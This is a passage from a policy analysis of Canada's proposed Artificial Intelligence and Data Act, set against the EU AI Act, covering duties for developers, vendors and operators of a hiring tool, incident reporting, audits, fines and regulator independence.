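A company that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning, and a system that profiles people can never qualify. The tool that ranks applicants would therefore almost certainly not qualify, because it evaluates them from their personal data. Autocorrect for an officer's finished report would fit the second situation if it were on the list at all. Because of this exemption, the witness who told the Canadian committee that Europe was making the same mistake by classifying whole domains was only partly right. AIDA had no equivalent, so a company with a harmless system in a listed class would have had to wait for cabinet to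 write a lighter rule or change the schedule.

The EU's exemption from high-risk status has not made classification simple. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) explain the distinctions at length but are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law definitively. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports that under the draft a hiring tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a decision, even when a human makes the final choice. The result is similar under AIDA's class 1.

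The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026. The official text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds paragraphs on safety components to Article 6 and leaves the exemption in Article 6(3) unchanged. The amendment also delayed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the act still demands too much of high-risk systems.

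## What those behind a high-impact system had to do

The 2022 bill gave every "person responsible" for a high-impact system nearly the same duties. The November 2023 motions divided the duties among companies that supply a model, companies that sell a system and companies that operate one. Under both versions, regulations would determine how much work most of the duties involved.

### The person responsible

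Besides assessing whether a system was high-impact and reducing its risks, the person responsible had further duties under the original text, the Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022). That person had to

- monitor whether people followed the measures against risk and whether the measures worked;
- keep general records of the measures and of the reasons for the assessment;
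- notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

The bill did not define "material harm". Cabinet would do so by regulation, according to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*.

Companies also had to publish a plain-language description of the system, and this duty already depended on a company's role. A seller had to explain the system's intended use, while an operator had to explain how it actually used the system. Both had to describe the kinds of output and the measures against risk.

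The other duties did not suit every role. A company that sold a hiring tool and had no further contact with it had to monitor its safeguards, just as the employer using the tool did. In its March 2023 companion document, the Government of Canada said that regulations would match each company's monitoring duties to its influence over the risk. In its example, Firm A sells a system and Firm B operates it. Firm A would test the product and supply documentation. Firm B would check that its own use was appropriate and monitor the results. If the system caused harm, Firm B would be liable only if it had failed in those operating duties.

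This division was sensible, but the bill did not guarantee it. According to Champagne's guide to the motions, developers still feared that they would be held responsible for what happened after they handed a system over.

### One hiring tool, three companies

The motions added a similar division to the act. Suppose a developer trains a model to score CVs, a vendor builds the model into a ranking tool, and a retail chain with stores in several provinces uses the tool to hire staff. The tool is high-impact because the schedule lists recruitment.

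Section 9 set out what the developer had to do before first offering the model for use in a high-impact system. The developer needed measures to govern the training data and to find and reduce biased output. It also had to write a model card describing the model and give it to the vendor, and keep records of the data and the development process. Section 9 mentioned only bias, although Champagne's guide described it as covering harm too. The section also did not require the developer to test whether its measures worked.

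The vendor did have to run tests. Before the tool first went on sale, section 10 required the vendor to

- assess the adverse effects of the intended use and of other uses it could reasonably foresee, such as choosing whom to lay off;
- set up measures against harm and biased output, and test them;
- build in features that let people oversee the tool;
- make sure that the tool worked reliably, even in unusual conditions;
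- write an operating manual and give it to the employer.

The vendor had to keep records of this work and of the data and processes behind the tool. In an exchange published by openparliament.ca, Tony Van Bynen noted that the bill as tabled required no conformity assessment before a system reached the market, so these tasks added substantially to its requirements.

The vendor was also responsible for the model inside its tool. If the developer had not written a model card or set up measures for the data, the vendor had to make sure that someone did, even if AIDA did not apply to the developer. In the companion document's example, a university researcher who publishes a model has no duties. That would probably have remained true under the motions, but a vendor using the researcher's model would have needed an account of training data it had never seen. Some vendors would therefore have had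 to choose a different model.

Section 11 applied to the retail chain as the tool's operator. The chain had to assign people to oversee the tool and set up its own measures against harm and bias. It also had to test those measures, because a tool that treats one group of applicants fairly may treat another unfairly. It had to give users a way to comment on the tool's performance and publish a plain-language description of the tool on a website. Section 11 did not require the chain to tell a rejected applicant that software had ranked her. However, section 6, which applied to all AI systems and not just high-impact ones, required the chain to tell her promptly if she was chatting with an AI system that she could have mistaken for a person.

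If the chain had reasonable grounds to believe that the vendor had skipped a step, it had to make sure the step was completed and keep the records itself, but it did not have to look for failures. A retailer could hardly check a vendor's bias tests, so it would probably have asked for a guarantee in the contract.

Under section 12, the vendor and the chain each needed a written accountability framework that named the staff involved, described their training and set out policies on risk and data. The model's developer did not need one. A company could adapt its framework to its size and the system's risks, so a small vendor could write a short one.

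A company could have more than one role. Many vendors host their software and adjust it for customers, and the companion document counted changing a system's settings during use as managing its operations. Such a vendor could have had the operator's duties as well as its own, and the motions did not specify how it would share them with the employer. If the chain retrained the tool on its own past hires and this changed the risks, section 10.2 treated the result as a new system, and the chain would have had to ensure that the section 10 work was done again.

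### Serious harm and near misses

Suppose the chain uses the tool to hire forklift drivers, and the tool's top-ranked applicant has a lapsed licence. A manager happens to notice before the applicant starts work. Nobody is hurt, but the chain now has reason to suspect that its safeguards do not work against a risk of serious injury.

Section 11 required the chain to investigate. If the safeguards had failed, it had to stop using the tool until it had better ones, report to the AI and Data Commissioner, and notify the Commissioner when it started again. The same steps applied if someone had been seriously hurt. Champagne's guide called cases like the forklift driver's "near misses", in which only luck or outside intervention prevents serious harm.

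This was stricter than the 2022 bill, which required only a notice to the minister. It was also narrower, because only the operator had to report and the threshold had changed from "material" harm to "serious" harm, which the motions did not define. A vendor that heard about the same fault from five customers had no express duty to tell the Commissioner, unless a regulation added one.

The incident rules were poorly suited to a hiring tool's most likely failure, which is bias. AIDA treated biased output, such as marking down women, separately from harm. Those behind the tool had to test for bias and reduce it, but their duty to stop and report depended on serious harm. Losing a job offer might count as serious economic loss, but a woman would have to show she would otherwise have got the job.

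Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, said on 5 February 2024 that the definition of harm should include harm to groups, such as damage to democracy, and harm to people's dignity, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 108* (2024). He gave the example of a biased hiring system. He said it is very hard to know whether a particular person was denied a job because of bias, but much easier to see that the system disadvantages a group.

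The government had replied to this kind of criticism in the companion document, noting that companies would have to look for bias in advance and that harm to many individuals at once would count as more severe. This is a fair answer for much of the hiring case, because an employer could use group statistics to find biased output, but it is weak for Cofone's other examples, such as misinformation that polarises voters. Section 10 required a platform to assess "adverse impacts", a phrase wide enough to include effects on society, but it required measures only against harm to individuals and biased output. A company that identified a danger to public debate would have had no duty under that section to reduce it, unless a regulation imposed one.

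### Systems with many purposes

Sections 7 and 8 set separate duties for the company behind a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot that people use for both recipes and legal letters. Most resembled the vendor's duties for a high-impact system, but two went further. A qualified third party had to assess the company's compliance before the system's release. The company also had to make its best efforts to ensure that people could recognise the system's text, images, audio or video as AI-generated, either unaided or with free software. According to Champagne's guide, the government asked only for best efforts because watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in the output, was still unreliable.

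A system could be both general-purpose and high-impact. A company that sold a chatbot for general use and also advertised it for ranking job applicants would have had both sets of duties. According to the guide, many providers would try to block high-impact uses instead. They would still have had to assess the effects under section 7 if they could foresee employers feeding CVs to their chatbots. A hiring tool built on such a chatbot would have been high-impact but not general-purpose, because its vendor had designed it for one field.

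Perkins feared that the general-purpose category would sweep in ordinary business software. He mentioned a company in his riding that was training AI to tell scallops from surf clams. That system had a single purpose, so it would have fallen outside the definition. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the Mila research institute in Montreal, told Perkins that general-purpose systems needed the extra oversight because they could be the most dangerous if misused.

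Bengio thought the duties began too late, since AIDA did not cover systems still in development. He wanted developers of the most powerful systems to register them with the government and show that they were safe before training was complete. Starting the duties at release is reasonable for the hiring tool, but less so for a system that could help someone plan a cyberattack, since a thief could steal the model before its release.

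### Audits, orders and fines

Under the motions, the Commissioner could demand a company's accountability framework at any time and recommend corrections. To conduct or order an audit, the Commissioner needed reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the rules or was likely to. The company had to pay for an audit it was ordered to carry out itself or to hire an independent auditor for. During an audit, the Commissioner could enter business premises, copy data and test the AI system. To test the hiring tool, for example, the Commissioner could have submitted pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's name.

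Only the minister could order an audited company to fix any problems the Commissioner found. If no fix was possible, the minister could take the system off the market. The minister could also shut down a high-impact or general-purpose system without an audit if there were reasonable grounds to believe it posed a risk of imminent and serious harm.

AIDA's highest fines for companies matched the figures Chhabra had given the committee for the privacy act. Under both acts, the limit was the greater of a dollar amount and a percentage of global revenue.

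| Offence | Company, on indictment | Company, summary conviction | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the duties in sections 6 to 12, or obstructing or misleading investigators | $10 million or 3% | $5 million or 2% | Fine |
| Criminal offences in sections 38 and 39 | $25 million or 5% | $20 million or 4% | Fine, or prison for up to five years less a day, or both |

Indictment is the procedure for more serious cases. The criminal offences applied to all AI systems, and there were three of them:

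- using personal information for AI while knowing or believing that someone had obtained it illegally;
- releasing a system that causes serious harm, while knowing that such harm is likely or being reckless about it;
- releasing a system in order to defraud the public and cause an individual substantial economic loss, where the loss occurs.

The 3% fine would have been harder to impose than its equivalent in the privacy act, which did not require a prosecution. Under AIDA, federal prosecutors had to decide to bring a case and then prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, and a company could avoid conviction by showing that it had taken due care. Cabinet could also create administrative penalties by regulation, but the government planned to do so only once the industry and the rules had matured. In the first years, a company that committed a minor violation would have received guidance or an order,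 and probably no fine.

The comparison of the old and new texts in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) shows that the motions did not change the penalty sections. The offence of obstruction therefore still protected the minister, people acting for the minister and independent auditors, but did not name the Commissioner, who would now be the main investigator. A court might have counted the Commissioner as acting for the minister, but the government could have removed the doubt by adding one word.

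AIDA also gave injured people no right to sue. Cofone thought that a single regulator with limited staff would miss too much, and wanted courts to be able to compensate individuals and groups. Under the bill, a fine on the retail chain would have gone to the state, and the applicants it had wrongly rejected would have needed another law, such as human rights legislation, to get compensation.

### A regulator inside the department

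The law firm Blakes, in *Federal government proposes new law*, contrasted the Privacy Commissioner, who is independent and answers to Parliament, with an AI and Data Commissioner who would work inside the minister's department. That department also promotes and funds the AI industry. Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, told the committee that the department's roles in regulating and promoting AI could conflict. She suggested an office fully separate from the department, with the power to impose penalties.

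The government argued in the companion document that enforcement decisions would shape policy while the field was young, so policy and enforcement should stay close together under the minister. By November 2023 it had made some concessions to critics. If the minister asked for an audit without reasonable grounds, the Commissioner had to refuse and give written reasons. The Commissioner also had to publish an annual report.

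Régis acknowledged the improvement but still thought the Commissioner too closely tied to the department, and the text supports her. The Commissioner would have been a departmental official chosen by the minister. If the minister chose nobody, the minister would exercise the Commissioner's powers. Even if an audit showed that a product was dangerous, the decision to take it off the market belonged to the minister, who was also responsible for the industry's growth.

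### The unwritten rules

In *AIDA companion document overview and questions* (2023), technology lawyer Barry Sookman dismissed the companion document as an "information and marketing document". He thought it failed to answer the charge that AIDA was a shell. The motions partly answered that charge by listing a vendor's tasks in the act. But six of the eight requirements in section 10 referred directly to regulations, including one to take "all measures prescribed by regulation". A vendor would have known that it needed a bias assessment, but not how thorough the assessment had to be.

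Perkins called this a "blank cheque" for the department. He said legislation takes five to ten years to come back to Parliament, so members should not pass an imperfect bill. But Bengio argued that because AI moves so quickly, an imperfect law with adaptable regulations was better than none. Perkins's figure supports Bengio's case, because technical rules fixed in a statute would stay out of date for just as long. It doesn't explain, however, why Parliament could not have set firmer limits on what the regulations might require.

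Another problem was the delay before the requirements took effect. The government expected to spend two years consulting on and drafting the first regulations, and systems already on the market would have had until a later date, also set by regulation, to comply. Bengio supported the bill but wanted some basic requirements to apply as soon as it passed.

### The burden compared with Europe's

On 7 February 2024, Rachel Curran of Meta told the committee that AIDA went well beyond the European Union's AI Act, at the time the strictest proposal anywhere. She said compliance costs would be "incredibly high" and some products might not launch in Canada. Her remarks are in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #109 for Industry, Science and Technology*. The Logic's *Tech giants to Ottawa* (2024) reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined Meta in warning that the law would deter useful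 AI. But several of the companies agreed that the bill should pass quickly with clearer definitions, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta may not bring some products to Canada unless proposed AI law* (2024).

Curran's claim was too broad for the hiring tool. The EU also requires the tool's vendor to manage risks, control data quality, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Champagne's guide compared the accountability framework to the quality management system the EU requires. The top EU fine for breaking most of these duties is also 3% of worldwide turnover. Her claim was stronger for general-purpose systems, because the EU does not generally require a third party to assess them before release. It was also stronger for the low-risk uses that Canada's broad classes covered but the EU could exempt.

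Curran conceded that Meta could afford to comply, but said Canada's own AI industry would suffer. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services urged the committee to hear from farms, banks and manufacturers that use AI without being AI companies. These businesses would often have been operators under section 11, with fewer duties than the vendors but also less expertise. Bengio thought binding rules would help responsible companies, which otherwise have to compete with rivals that spend less on safety.

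Foster and Google's Jeanette Patell suggested relying more on existing regulators, such as Health Canada, which already know the risks in their fields. This would work well for medical software and bank lending, but less well for the hiring tool, because no single regulator supervises recruitment across the economy. Human rights commissions can act on discrimination, but people can't complain if they don't know that a biased system rejected them, and the government had pointed out in the companion document that they may never learn this.
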